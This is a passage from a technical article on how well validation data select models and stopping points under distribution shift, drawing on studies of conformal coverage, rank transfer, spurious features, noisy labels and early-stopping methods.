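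Yet the same survey measured the change from one week to the next with a median error of 0.3 points. Weekly changes are small, so a smaller error is partly expected, but even allowing for that, the survey measured them as accurately as a random sample of about 1,900 people. It presumably over-represented the same kinds of people every week, so most of the bias cancelled out when one week's estimate was subtracted from the next.

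The distinction between estimating risk and selecting a model also applies when there is no shift. In *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Arlot and Celisse explain that good selection requires the difference between two models' scores to have the same sign as the difference between their risks, and that the method with the best risk estimates does not always select the best model. They cite experiments in which leave-one-out cross-validation gave the most accurate risk estimates, but ten-fold cross-validation chose better models.

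In the ImageNet study, accuracy fell by almost twelve points on the first new test set, but the order of the models hardly changed. The next section covers *rank transfer*, or how often the order holds in this way.

### The shift ladder

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) gives the most direct recent measurement of both errors. It tests 12 methods on seven engineering data sets. Each method returns a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. *Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Four of the methods are *conformal*, meaning they measure a model's errors on held-out pool examples and set the width of the interval so that about 95% of those examples fall inside. A conformal interval therefore relies on the pool in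 the same way as a validation score.

Each data set has a variable that a real user might push beyond the training data, such as the age of concrete, the outdoor temperature at a power plant or the speed of a ship. Lawal and colleagues tested every method at three levels of shift:

- **No shift:** a random split of the pool.
- **Soft shift:** the target data lean towards one end of the variable but overlap the pool.
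- **Hard shift:** on five data sets, the target lies entirely beyond the pool's range. On the other two, the relation between inputs and answer changes, through a new kind of engine fault or the first winter of an air-quality sensor.

They tuned every method on pool data only, as a developer would have to before putting it into use.

With no shift, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the test points on every data set. Under soft shift, average coverage fell modestly, but for most methods coverage in the worst subgroup was 0.05 to 0.10 below the average. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that give an interval for every input had average coverage between 0.40 and 0.75. Coverage averaged 0.46 on the five data sets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the other two.

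A data set on heating buildings shows one cause of the error. Models built from decision trees, which predict a constant beyond the range of their training data, were trained on buildings with glazing up to 25% and tested on buildings with 40%. Two of them predicted an average heating load of about 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, when the true average was 25.4. Their prediction intervals covered 2% to 4% of the true values. Calibrating on pool data could not help, because the pool residuals came from a region where the models were accurate.

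The size of such a failure is hard to guess from the shift alone. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain classification tasks that all went through the same change of period in 2020. The conformal method returns a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Across the tasks, actual coverage ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% on validation data and from 12% to 100% on later data. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with the loss of coverage. The worst failures came from models that drew about half of their predictive power from a single feature, although one such model lost almost no coverage. This fits the covariance formula, in which the damage depends on where a model errs as well as on how far the inputs move.

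Lawal and colleagues also measured the order error. For each tunable method, they compared the improvement over the default settings on pool validation data with the improvement on the test data. Their score penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value.

| Test data | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Share of cases where tuning beat the default |
|---|---|---|
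| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under soft shift, pool validation was as useful for choosing settings as it was with no shift, even though coverage fell. Under hard shift it was no better than chance. Individual results varied widely around the average: one choice made on pool data cut a conformal method's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 on a ship-propulsion data set and raised it from 0.25 to 0.72 on the heating data. The seven data sets, three of them simulated, are too few to show how often such changes occur, and each has only one shift variable. The contrast between soft and hard shift is based on 280 comparisons per level, though many of these share a data set.

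The twelfth method instead gives more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new input. When too few do, it returns an infinite interval, which amounts to making no prediction. Under hard shift it returned infinite intervals for 85% of points on average, and for 98% in the five extrapolation data sets. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response to extrapolation, since the pool holds no information about the target region. Coverage of the finite intervals was mostly close to 95%, but on the concrete data, where only 3% of points (about eight per run) received one, it was 67%.

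Declining was also common under soft shift, where the pool and target overlap. On the six data sets where the researchers knew the true weights, the method declined on 26% of points with estimated weights and on 28% with the exact ones. It declined because the weighting left too few calibration examples with substantial weight, not because the weights were poorly estimated.

The method answered far more often on the two data sets where the relation between inputs and answer had changed, because the inputs were still similar to those seen before. It answered for 63% of points with the new engine fault and 32% with the winter sensor, and covered 0.97 and 0.95 of those points. This coverage was not guaranteed, because weights computed from the inputs cannot correct a change in how the answers depend on them.

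## When does the validation set still pick the best model, and when does it pick the wrong one?

A developer choosing between models only needs the validation set to rank them in the right order. To measure this, called *rank transfer*, researchers rank a set of candidates by validation loss and again by loss on target data, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. This requires labelled target data, so the evidence comes from benchmarks, where researchers have labelled data for both validation and target.

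Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that pool accuracy and target accuracy rise together across a wide range of models and shifts. When they do, ordinary validation is enough for choosing a model. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the two can also move in opposite directions. (ID and OOD, for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, are their terms for pool and target data.) In that case, a developer who picks the model with the highest validation score misses the models that do best on the target data.

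### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large image networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on target data against its accuracy on held-out pool data. On most of the shifts they studied, the points fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. R², which is 1 for a perfect linear fit, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on a benchmark of small photographs and tested on a re-collected version of it. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on images from later years and unfavourable regions.

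The line was usually well below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy on the target, but they kept their ranking. Changing the hyperparameters, the amount of training data or the number of epochs almost always moved a model along the line.

The points form a straight line only after a change of scale called the probit, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues use this scale in a simple model of why the line appears. Two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and spread σ. The shift moves the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, moves the second to the mirror image of that point, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier whose weights θ have length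 1,

> probit(pool accuracy) = θ·μ / σ
>
> probit(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · (θ·μ / σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ)

The first term of the second line is a fixed multiple of the pool value, so by itself it puts every classifier on one straight line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the pool has about 87.5% on the target, and one with 90% has about 81.5%, so their ranking does not change. The second term moves a classifier off this straight line by an amount that depends on how much its weights overlap with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is close to zero if the weights are unrelated to the shift.

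Much of the disagreement comes down to whether θ·Δ is small in practice. It is small when the shift is unrelated to what the models learned. If the shift changes features that the models rely on, the classifiers that rely on them most lose the most accuracy. Miller and colleagues point out that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift.

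They also found exceptions. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to classify whether a patch contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Adding plain random noise to the small photographs also weakened the linear relationship (R² = 0.44), while noise with the same covariance as the photographs mostly preserved it (0.93).

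On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet and networks trained from scratch followed different lines relating validation accuracy to target accuracy. When this happens, two models with equal validation accuracy can differ on the target, so validation accuracy cannot be used to choose between them. On other datasets, including the satellite images, both groups followed the same line.

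Even when R² is close to 1, the validation set can pick the wrong model. Miller and colleagues' plots cover models from poor to excellent, and the validation set easily separates those. A developer usually has to choose among a few strong candidates with similar scores, where small departures from the line can change which one ranks first.

### The five patterns

Teney and colleagues describe four patterns that Wenzel and colleagues observed in an earlier large study, and add a fifth, a falling line, that did not appear in that study.

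| Pattern across models | Cause | Consequence for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift: what works on the pool also works on the target | The validation set picks well |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: several features give the same high pool accuracy, but some fail on the target | Candidates tie on validation, so the choice is luck |
| Flat line at low target accuracy | Severe shift: almost nothing the models learned carries over | No candidate is worth choosing |
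| No trend | Underspecification on a harder task, where training also produces models of varying pool accuracy | The validation score is nearly uninformative |
| Falling line | Misspecification: a feature helps on the pool and misleads on the target | The validation set systematically picks worse models |

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a simple example of such a feature. If the cows in a photo collection usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. The background is a *spurious* feature, which predicts the label in the pool but has no lasting connection to it. Relying on the background does no harm if the target has the same mix of backgrounds. If the target instead shows cows on sand and camels on grass, the models that rely most on the background do best on the pool and worst on the target.

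### Falling lines on real data

Teney and colleagues looked for a pattern on Camelyon17 in which test accuracy falls as validation accuracy rises. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinarily trained classifiers. To get a more diverse set, they also trained classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty whenever two in a group responded to the same features in the same way.

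Among the ordinary classifiers that shared a starting network, pool accuracy varied little, but higher pool accuracy mostly went with lower target accuracy. Among the diverse classifiers, which covered a much wider range, target accuracy clearly rose with pool accuracy up to a point and then fell.

The evidence is strongest for the diverse classifiers, which few developers would train. Among the ordinary classifiers, the trend is sometimes visible only in an enlarged plot. Still, a developer who tries methods meant to improve robustness may well produce candidates with slightly lower pool accuracy, and would then discard them because of their lower validation scores.

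The same data show why the pattern did not appear in earlier studies. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten starting networks together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, they got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The starting networks differ in overall target accuracy, which hides the trend within each one, and fixing the training length removes much of the variation that produces the trend. Trying many architectures does not solve this, because different architectures often learn similar features.

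They then tested five more datasets, training standard models with several common methods and ten seeds, and found falling trends to some extent on four:

- On research abstracts that a model must sort by subject, with later papers as the target, the trade-off was clear.
- On a synthetic set of bird photographs, where the pairing of bird and background reverses in the test data, it was also clear.
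- On online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, it was pronounced for fully retrained language models and minimal for classifiers on frozen features.
- On school yearbook portraits from different periods, accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The exception was predicting hospital readmission, where the trend was mostly positive. The strength of the effect varies a great deal across the four cases, and the bird photographs were built to show it. Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common falling lines are, but their results show that a rising line cannot be assumed without checking.

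### One stable feature and one misleading feature

Teney and colleagues also give a minimal linear model in which the trade-off arises. In a version with two features, the task is to predict y = x₁ + ε, where x₁ is a stable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. The misleading feature x₂ equals y plus its own noise, whose variance v is 0.25 in the pool and 4 on the target. As a result, x₂ predicts y well in the pool but poorly on the target. This is concept shift, because the same value of x₂ implies a different y in the pool than on the target.

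Consider models that predict (1 − b)·x₁ + b·x₂, where b is the weight on the misleading feature. The expected squared error is

> (1 − b)² + b² · v

| Weight b on the misleading feature | Pool error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Training on the pool leads to b = 0.8, which minimises the pool error but gives a target error more than three times its lowest value. Whether the two errors move together or in opposite directions depends on the candidate models. If all of them have b below 0.2, both errors fall as b increases. Between 0.2 and 0.8, lowering the pool error raises the target error. The rise and fall on Camelyon17 has the same shape.

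More data from the pool does not help, because it only brings the estimate of b closer to 0.8. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear regression, adding a spurious feature always lowers the pool risk, and raises the target risk if the feature's noise changes enough between the pool and target distributions.

### Memorised label errors

Later work found that fitting wrong training labels can also make target accuracy fall as accuracy on held-out data from the training pool rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had linked the label to the geographic region, a link that the target data lacked. When the training labels were correct, networks with higher pool accuracy also tended to have higher target accuracy. The trend reversed when the researchers corrupted labels with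 probability 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every training example. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size kept networks from fitting the wrong labels, the trend was still positive but weaker.

A network can fit a wrong label only by putting weight on details that are irrelevant to the right one. This does little harm on the pool, where those details vary as they did in training, but a shift that changes them can turn many correct answers into wrong ones. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, enlarging a noisy training set kept raising accuracy on the pool but lowered it on the target, because a constant share of wrong labels in a larger set gives the model more of them to memorise.

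Most annotated pools contain far less corruption than that, and the effect also required the spurious link to region. The result is most relevant to carelessly labelled pools with a known shortcut, particularly if the candidate models reach perfect training accuracy.

### Do benchmarks contain the harmful shifts?

Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained over 20,000 models on ten image and text datasets and found that the relation between pool accuracy and target accuracy depends on the dataset. On some datasets, target accuracy rose linearly with pool accuracy. On others, the last few points of pool accuracy brought the largest gains on the target. On the toxic-comment data, the gains levelled off, so a better validation score meant almost no improvement on the target. On Colored MNIST, target accuracy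 fell as pool accuracy rose, because the colours of its handwritten digits predict the label in training and predict the opposite label in the test data.

They also found that the validation set could not detect a difference between two families of optimiser, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Both families gave similar accuracy on the pool, but at equal pool accuracy the simpler family did better on the target in 11 of 12 tasks. On the toxic-comment data, the best target accuracy was 60% with one of the simpler optimisers and 47% with Adam, a popular adaptive one.

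Researchers still disagree about what the many rising lines mean. One reading is that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the benchmarks are at fault, because their target data do not include the shifts in spurious features that would cause harm. On this view, a rising line shows that a benchmark is a poor test of robustness. This establishes what a test of spurious features should contain, but not how often a model in use meets such a shift.

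Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, studied benchmarks where pool and target accuracy have a positive linear correlation across models. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used an optimisation procedure to search the target data for the subset on which the two accuracies were most negatively correlated. They then confirmed the result on models not used in the search.

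On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, so the remaining 23% must have produced the positive trend. On wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. This subset contained more animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the other images tended to look like the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of a daylight picture. The largest subset with a clearly negative trend ranged from 6% of the target images on a benchmark of drawings and photographs to 77% on the X-rays.

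A search for the subset with the most negative correlation will naturally find a bad one, and no hospital serves exactly those 55,000 patients. However, random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so neither subset size nor difficulty alone explains the reversal. The model with the best average on the target could therefore be a poor choice for a large and recognisable group of cases.

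### Forty-eight networks for biology

Nagarsekar and colleagues measured rank transfer directly on eight biological prediction tasks. In each run, they trained 48 new configurations of a simple neural network, varying the learning rate, width, depth and two kinds of regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely). Every network trained for 100 epochs without early stopping, so the validation set was used only for the final choice. They did 20 or 30 runs per task.

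Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the five small-molecule tasks. The researchers designed one of these tasks to make rank transfer fail. Its validation molecules shared their core structures, called scaffolds, with the training molecules, while all its target molecules had new scaffolds. Rank transfer on that task was still 0.72. It was much lower on the three tasks outside this group, which involved drugs absent from training and two sets of protein variants.

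The table shows the median squared error for an average candidate, for the network chosen using the validation set, and for *oracle selection*, which means choosing the network with the lowest error on labelled target data. Developers can't do this in practice, but it shows how much better selection could have reduced the error. Errors are comparable only within a row, and the table excludes networks in which more than half of the units had stopped responding to any input.

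| Task | Rank transfer | Average candidate | Validation's pick | Oracle selection | Runs in which the average candidate beat validation's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat solubility of molecules, new scaffolds | 0.72 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.477 | 0 of 20 |
| Response of cancer cells to unseen drugs | 0.19 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.667 | 9 of 20 |
| Amylase, an enzyme | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 12 of 20 |
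| Hydrophobic core of a protein | −0.10 | 23.05 | 22.92 | 20.58 | 11 of 30 |

Selecting networks by validation achieved most of the available gain on the solubility task. On the hydrophobic-core task, it was barely better than choosing at random, although the candidates included clearly better networks. Every target protein variant in that task is fitter than any in the training data. The networks that did best on the target were wider than those selected by validation, with about twice the learning rate and less regularisation. Strong regularisation suits predictions within the range of the training data, but here it seems to have hindered the extrapolation that the target required.

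Nagarsekar and colleagues ran search algorithms that use earlier validation results to propose new settings, and increased the budget from 8 to 48 trials. This lowered the target error on tasks where rank transfer was good. It did not help on the hydrophobic-core task, where two guided searches ended with errors of 23.29 and 23.12, compared with 22.79 for random search.

A target that is just harder does not necessarily change the ranking of the models. The researchers built an artificial split of the drug data by moving the examples that were difficult for every network into the target, expecting this to make model selection fail. In the two reported runs, rank transfer instead rose to 0.83 and 0.71, from 0.19 on the unmodified task. The same examples were hard for all the candidates, so their performance fell by similar amounts. In the earlier worked example with easy and hard cases, the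 ranking changed only because one model lost far more on hard cases than the other.

The size of the input shift was also a weak guide to whether the validation set would pick the best model. On two molecular datasets, Nagarsekar and colleagues increased the shift in five steps, from a random split to pure extrapolation in the inputs. Rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40 on one dataset and from 0.74 to 0.64 on the other. But in the engineering data of Lawal and colleagues, tuning on pool data was no better than chance once the target was outside the pool's range. The ranking of models can stay the same when inputs fall outside the training data, but it changes when a different kind of model suits the target.

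All the networks in the biology study were small and trained from scratch on fixed descriptions of molecules and proteins. On the solubility task, the models chosen using the validation set had an average error of 0.66, while the best published result was about 0.46. Large pretrained models might rank differently, as they sometimes did in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

### Can the network's own geometry replace validation?

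If the validation set cannot rank the candidates, a developer might instead use properties of the trained networks that need no validation data. Many researchers have linked good generalisation to *flat minima*. Training ends at a minimum, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the training loss much. The minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. Nagarsekar and colleagues tested this eigenvalue and a substitute of their own that takes less computation, the average squared activity of the network's units. They expected both measures to become more useful as validation rankings transferred less well to the test data.

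The results did not support this. On the molecular tasks, the activity signal selected models about as well as validation did, and on the solubility task with new scaffolds, adding it to the validation ranking helped slightly. On the hydrophobic-core task, where help was most needed, adding it to the ranking raised the median error from 22.92 to 23.49. Choosing by the largest eigenvalue gave 25.33, worse than an average candidate. Among networks of one fixed size on that task, sharper minima were associated with lower target error, the opposite of what flat-minimum theory predicts.

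A model's target loss is its training loss plus its generalisation gap, so a signal that measures the gap perfectly can still pick the wrong model. Suppose one network has a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, and another has a training loss of 0.4 and a gap of 0.1. The signal will favour the second, although its target loss is 0.5 and the first network's is 0.4. This is one reason why the activity signal, which tracked the gap on most of the tasks, was not enough to pick the best model.

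The most misleading result came from the amylase task, where the activity signal beat validation in all 20 runs and cut the error by 1.39 before the researchers removed the unresponsive networks. In a typical selected network, 99.8% of the units were dead, meaning they output zero on every example checked. Such a network has almost no activity and very low curvature, so it scores well on both signals. It predicts nearly the same value for every protein variant, close to the training average, and its error of 1.145 matched that of always guessing the average.

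In 18 of 20 runs on this task, no network that survived the filter beat guessing the average. But a constant prediction is useless for choosing which variants to make, and in 14 of the 20 runs the selected network gave every variant exactly the same prediction. With the collapsed networks removed, the signal's advantage fell to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. Nagarsekar and colleagues advise checking for collapsed networks before trusting any criterion that rewards low activity, low complexity or low curvature.

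## What happens to early stopping when the validation set does not match?

Early stopping also uses validation scores to choose a model, in this case from the checkpoints of a single run. It picks the best checkpoint for the test data only if that checkpoint also scores best on the validation set.

Stopping by validation score comes too late if what the network learns between an early and a late checkpoint helps on the pool but hurts on the target, and too early if it helps only on the target. Teney and colleagues found some evidence of this in their tissue images, where much of the falling trend disappeared once they compared only classifiers trained for the same number of epochs.

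Early stopping also limits the candidates. Once training ends at epoch 30, nobody can choose epoch 300.

### Three checkpoints

The earlier pool has 90% easy cases and 10% hard ones, while the target is split evenly between the two. Suppose a developer saves three checkpoints of one network.

| Checkpoint | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Pool error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
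| Epoch 5 | 8% | 25% | 9.7% | 16.5% |
| Epoch 10 | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Epoch 20 | 2% | 40% | 5.8% | 21.0% |

Up to epoch 10 the network improves on both easy and hard cases, so the rising validation score is a good reason to keep training. Between epochs 10 and 20 it gains 3 points on easy cases and loses 20 on hard ones. This is a net gain of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 = 0.7 points on the pool, but a net loss of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 points on the target.

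The validation error falls at every check, so training runs to epoch 20 and returns a checkpoint with a target error of 21%. Stopping at epoch 10 would have given 12.5%. Nothing in the validation curve looks wrong. Changing the patience doesn't help, because patience only matters when the curve stops improving.

Early stopping can also choose too early an epoch. Suppose another network has errors of 2% and 40% at epoch 20, and 4% and 30% at epoch 40. Its pool error rises from 5.8% to 6.6%, so early stopping returns epoch 20, even though the network's target error falls from 21% to 17%.

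### Stopping too early

Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, trained image classifiers far past the usual stopping point. They used four data sets in which each object appears under several conditions, such as the direction it faces or the lighting. In one, a robot arm photographed five objects under five kinds of light. The training and validation images covered some combinations of object and condition, and the target images covered the rest. A network saw every object and every kind of light during training, but it might never have seen the cup under the fourth light, for example.

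Accuracy on the pool levelled off within 100 epochs, but accuracy on the unseen combinations often kept rising slowly when the researchers continued training to 1,000. It was higher after 1,000 epochs than after 100 in 9 of 12 settings, by up to 22.2 percentage points. Early stopping based on pool accuracy would have ended training before these gains.

Sakai and colleagues used a separate trial to choose the learning rates for both the short and long runs, based on accuracy on unseen combinations. Developers usually can't choose them this way. The experiment also provides no rule for when to stop, because the long runs lasted as long as the computing budget allowed, about a week. The gains were small on photographs of toy vehicles.

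Their explanation is that units deep in the network gradually come to respond to one kind of object whatever the condition. Across all their experiments, a measure of this correlated strongly with accuracy on unseen combinations (0.89). But long training raised the measure in only 6 of the 12 settings, and accuracy also rose in 4 of the other 6, so something else must also improve accuracy.

*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) reports premature stopping on BCCD, a set of blood-cell images. With a random split, the validation score peaked at 92.4% while the test score stayed at 85.6%. With a different split and training method, the validation score was 88.8% and the test score was 89.2%. This is weaker evidence, because a gap between the scores doesn't show that the best epoch has moved. If the validation score were seven points too high at every epoch, early stopping would still return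 the right checkpoint. The new training method may also account for much of the improvement.

Naganuma and colleagues compared the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy against the last epoch on four image data sets. On two of them, which mix photographs with artwork, the stopped checkpoint tended to be better on both the target and the pool, though stopping made little difference for networks trained with Adam. Results were similar but noisier on the third, which combines four photograph collections. Ordinary early stopping helped on these data sets, or at least did no harm.

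The fourth was Colored MNIST, in which colour predicts the wrong label in the target data. After the stopping point, networks trained with Adam lost validation accuracy but gained target accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues suggest that these networks then memorised individual training images and so relied less on colour. They regard this as a quirk of the artificial data.

The size of the effect is clearest in the choice between whole runs. The ten Adam models with the best validation accuracy averaged about 10% on the target. The ten chosen by oracle selection averaged 52%, close to the 50% that guessing gives with two classes. Memorising mostly stopped the networks from being systematically wrong, whereas a network that had learned the digits' shapes would have scored about 85%.

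### Stopping too late

The best measurements of late stopping come from *meta-learning*, in which a network trains on many small classification tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. In a typical task, the network sees one labelled image of each of five unfamiliar classes and then sorts further images into those classes. Developers usually decide when to stop training by measuring accuracy on validation tasks, which they build from classes held out of the training data set. But the network may later be used on tasks from an entirely different data set, such as handwritten characters for a network trained on sketches.

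Guiroy, Pal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping*, found that target accuracy can start to fall while validation accuracy is still rising. They proposed a way to detect the turning point from five unlabelled target images, by comparing the network's *activations*, the outputs of its internal units, on target and validation images:

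1. Train as usual, saving checkpoints, and find the one with the highest validation accuracy.
2. For every checkpoint up to that one, run both sets of images through the network. Summarise the activations in each layer by four averages: of the units' mean activations, of the squares of those means, of the squared activations, and of the products of pairs of different units.
3. For each layer and each average, plot one curve over training for the target images and one for the validation images. For every possible starting point, compute the correlation between the two curves from there to the validation peak, reverse its sign and multiply it by the length of the interval.
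4. Find the layer, average and starting point with the largest product, and return the checkpoint at that starting point.

For example, a correlation of −0.8 over the last 30 checkpoints gives 24 and beats a correlation of −0.9 over the last 10, which gives 9. If the curves never move in opposite directions, the method returns the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

Guiroy and colleagues tested this on three meta-learning algorithms, averaging over many pairs of training and target data sets. Guessing would give 20%.

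| Algorithm | Accuracy, stopped by validation | Accuracy, stopped by activations | Best accuracy in the run | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.01% | 40.51% | 41.11% | 71% |
| Prototypical networks | 36.87% | 37.35% | 38.13% | 38% |
| Matching networks | 41.78% | 42.09% | 43.19% | 22% |

The method can only return the checkpoint chosen by validation or an earlier one, so any accuracy it recovers was lost by stopping too late. For MAML, this accounts for at least 1.5 points of the 2.1-point gap. The rest could come from stopping too late or too early.

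Where early stopping on the validation set gave an accuracy more than 5% below the best, the method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 15% elsewhere. The improvements are modest in absolute terms, though, and most of the tests used a small four-layer network.

The researchers also tried a simpler use of the same five images. They gave the images random labels, fine-tuned the network on them and tracked its loss. Using this loss to decide when to stop widened the gap by 54% on average. They also tried validating on a third data set, different from both the training and target data. This sometimes beat ordinary validation, but the result depended heavily on which data set they used. In the tests for *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, choosing epochs and settings on a deliberately shifted validation set gave target results similar to or slightly better than those from validating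 on the pool. The next section covers how to build such a set.

### Noisy labels

When the pool contains labelling errors, a form of concept shift, the stopping point has a large effect on the result because networks tend to learn the common patterns first and memorise the wrong labels later.

Toner and Storkey asked whether developers need clean validation labels to decide when to stop training. They took clean data sets, corrupted the training and validation labels in the same way, and stopped training after ten epochs without a gain in accuracy on the noisy validation set. They then measured accuracy on clean test data. Allowing for the spread between runs, test accuracy matched or beat that from stopping on a clean validation set in 93% of 60 combinations of data set and loss function. On handwritten digits with random label errors, a standard network reached 88.4% test accuracy with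 noisy validation labels, 88.3% with clean ones and 34.2% without early stopping.

This fits the earlier formula for random errors, in which the better model still scores higher as long as the multiplier 1 − cη/(c − 1) is positive. With ten classes, the multiplier reaches zero at 90% wrong labels, and beyond that the ranking reverses. The multiplier also shrinks the differences between checkpoints. A true gap of 2 points becomes 1.1 points at 40% noise and 0.2 points at 80%, so a noisy validation set has to be larger to show the same difference.

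Toner and Storkey call noise *class-preserving* if, for every input, the most likely label is still the correct one. As soon as they raised the noise past the level where this fails, stopping on noisy labels did worse than stopping on clean ones. For one systematic pattern of errors on the digits, that happened at 33% noise. The wolves in the earlier example also break the condition, because 60% of them are labelled as dogs.

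Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good choice. Toner and Storkey prove that random errors spread evenly over all classes are the only noise for which the model with the lowest noisy error rate is the best one for any models and data. In one test with 42% of the labels systematically wrong, they used noisy validation accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and ended up with an accuracy 18% below the best available. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. They can't fully explain why networks do so much better than the theory guarantees. They also added the label errors by program, and annotators' real mistakes may be less orderly.

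On one of the ten data sets, training to the end beat early stopping for all six loss functions, even when the validation labels were clean. Training with early stopping had probably reached the patience limit before a later improvement. With noisy labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, so a rule that stops training during the rise misses the second fall.

### Stopping without held-out data

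Since a mismatched validation set can mislead early stopping, developers might do without one. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, a method that uses the training set instead. It counts the training examples whose predicted labels changed since the previous epoch, averages this count over the last few epochs, and stops training at the first local minimum of the average.

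The count falls at first, as the network learns patterns that many examples share and its predictions settle. It rises when the network starts to fit many wrong labels, because predictions become unstable again, even on correctly labelled examples. In one experiment, more than half of the correctly labelled examples lost their stable predictions after this point. The count falls again when the network has memorised nearly all the examples, so the method uses the first minimum, not the lowest one.

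Across many networks, data sets and noise levels from 10% to 80%, Label Wave selected a checkpoint whose test accuracy was within one percentage point of the best in the run. On small photographs with 40% wrong labels, its test accuracy was 81.6%, against 80.3% with 5% of the data held out for validation and 77.4% with 30% held out. Part of the advantage comes from training on all the data. Even a well-chosen stopping point can give a poor model. When 80% of labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image, the best checkpoint had a test accuracy of 20.6% and Label Wave's had 20.1%.

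Label Wave is designed to detect the moment when memorising exceptions disturbs what the network has already learned. If annotators consistently make the same mistake, that mistake is a common pattern, and a network could learn it early without any disturbance. The method also uses no target inputs, so it cannot detect a covariate shift.

An older method has the same limit. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should change to reduce the training loss. A gradient computed from M examples is only an estimate, and its sampling variance for weight k is about σ_k²/M. Their rule is to stop when

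> (1/D) · Σ M · g_k² / σ_k² < 1,

where D is the number of weights and g_k the gradient for weight k. Below 1, the gradients are no larger than chance would produce if the risk had already reached its minimum, so further training would mostly fit accidents of the sample. The derivation assumes that the training examples come from the distribution that matters. Under a shift, the rule finds a good place to stop for R_S, which may be a poor one for R_T.

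### The choice of validation metric

A mismatched validation set and a badly chosen validation score are separate problems. In the three-checkpoint example, the developer monitors the error rate, which is what users care about, but still stops at the wrong epoch because the validation set has the wrong mix of cases. Developers can also choose a poor checkpoint using a validation set from the right distribution if the score they monitor does not measure what they care about.

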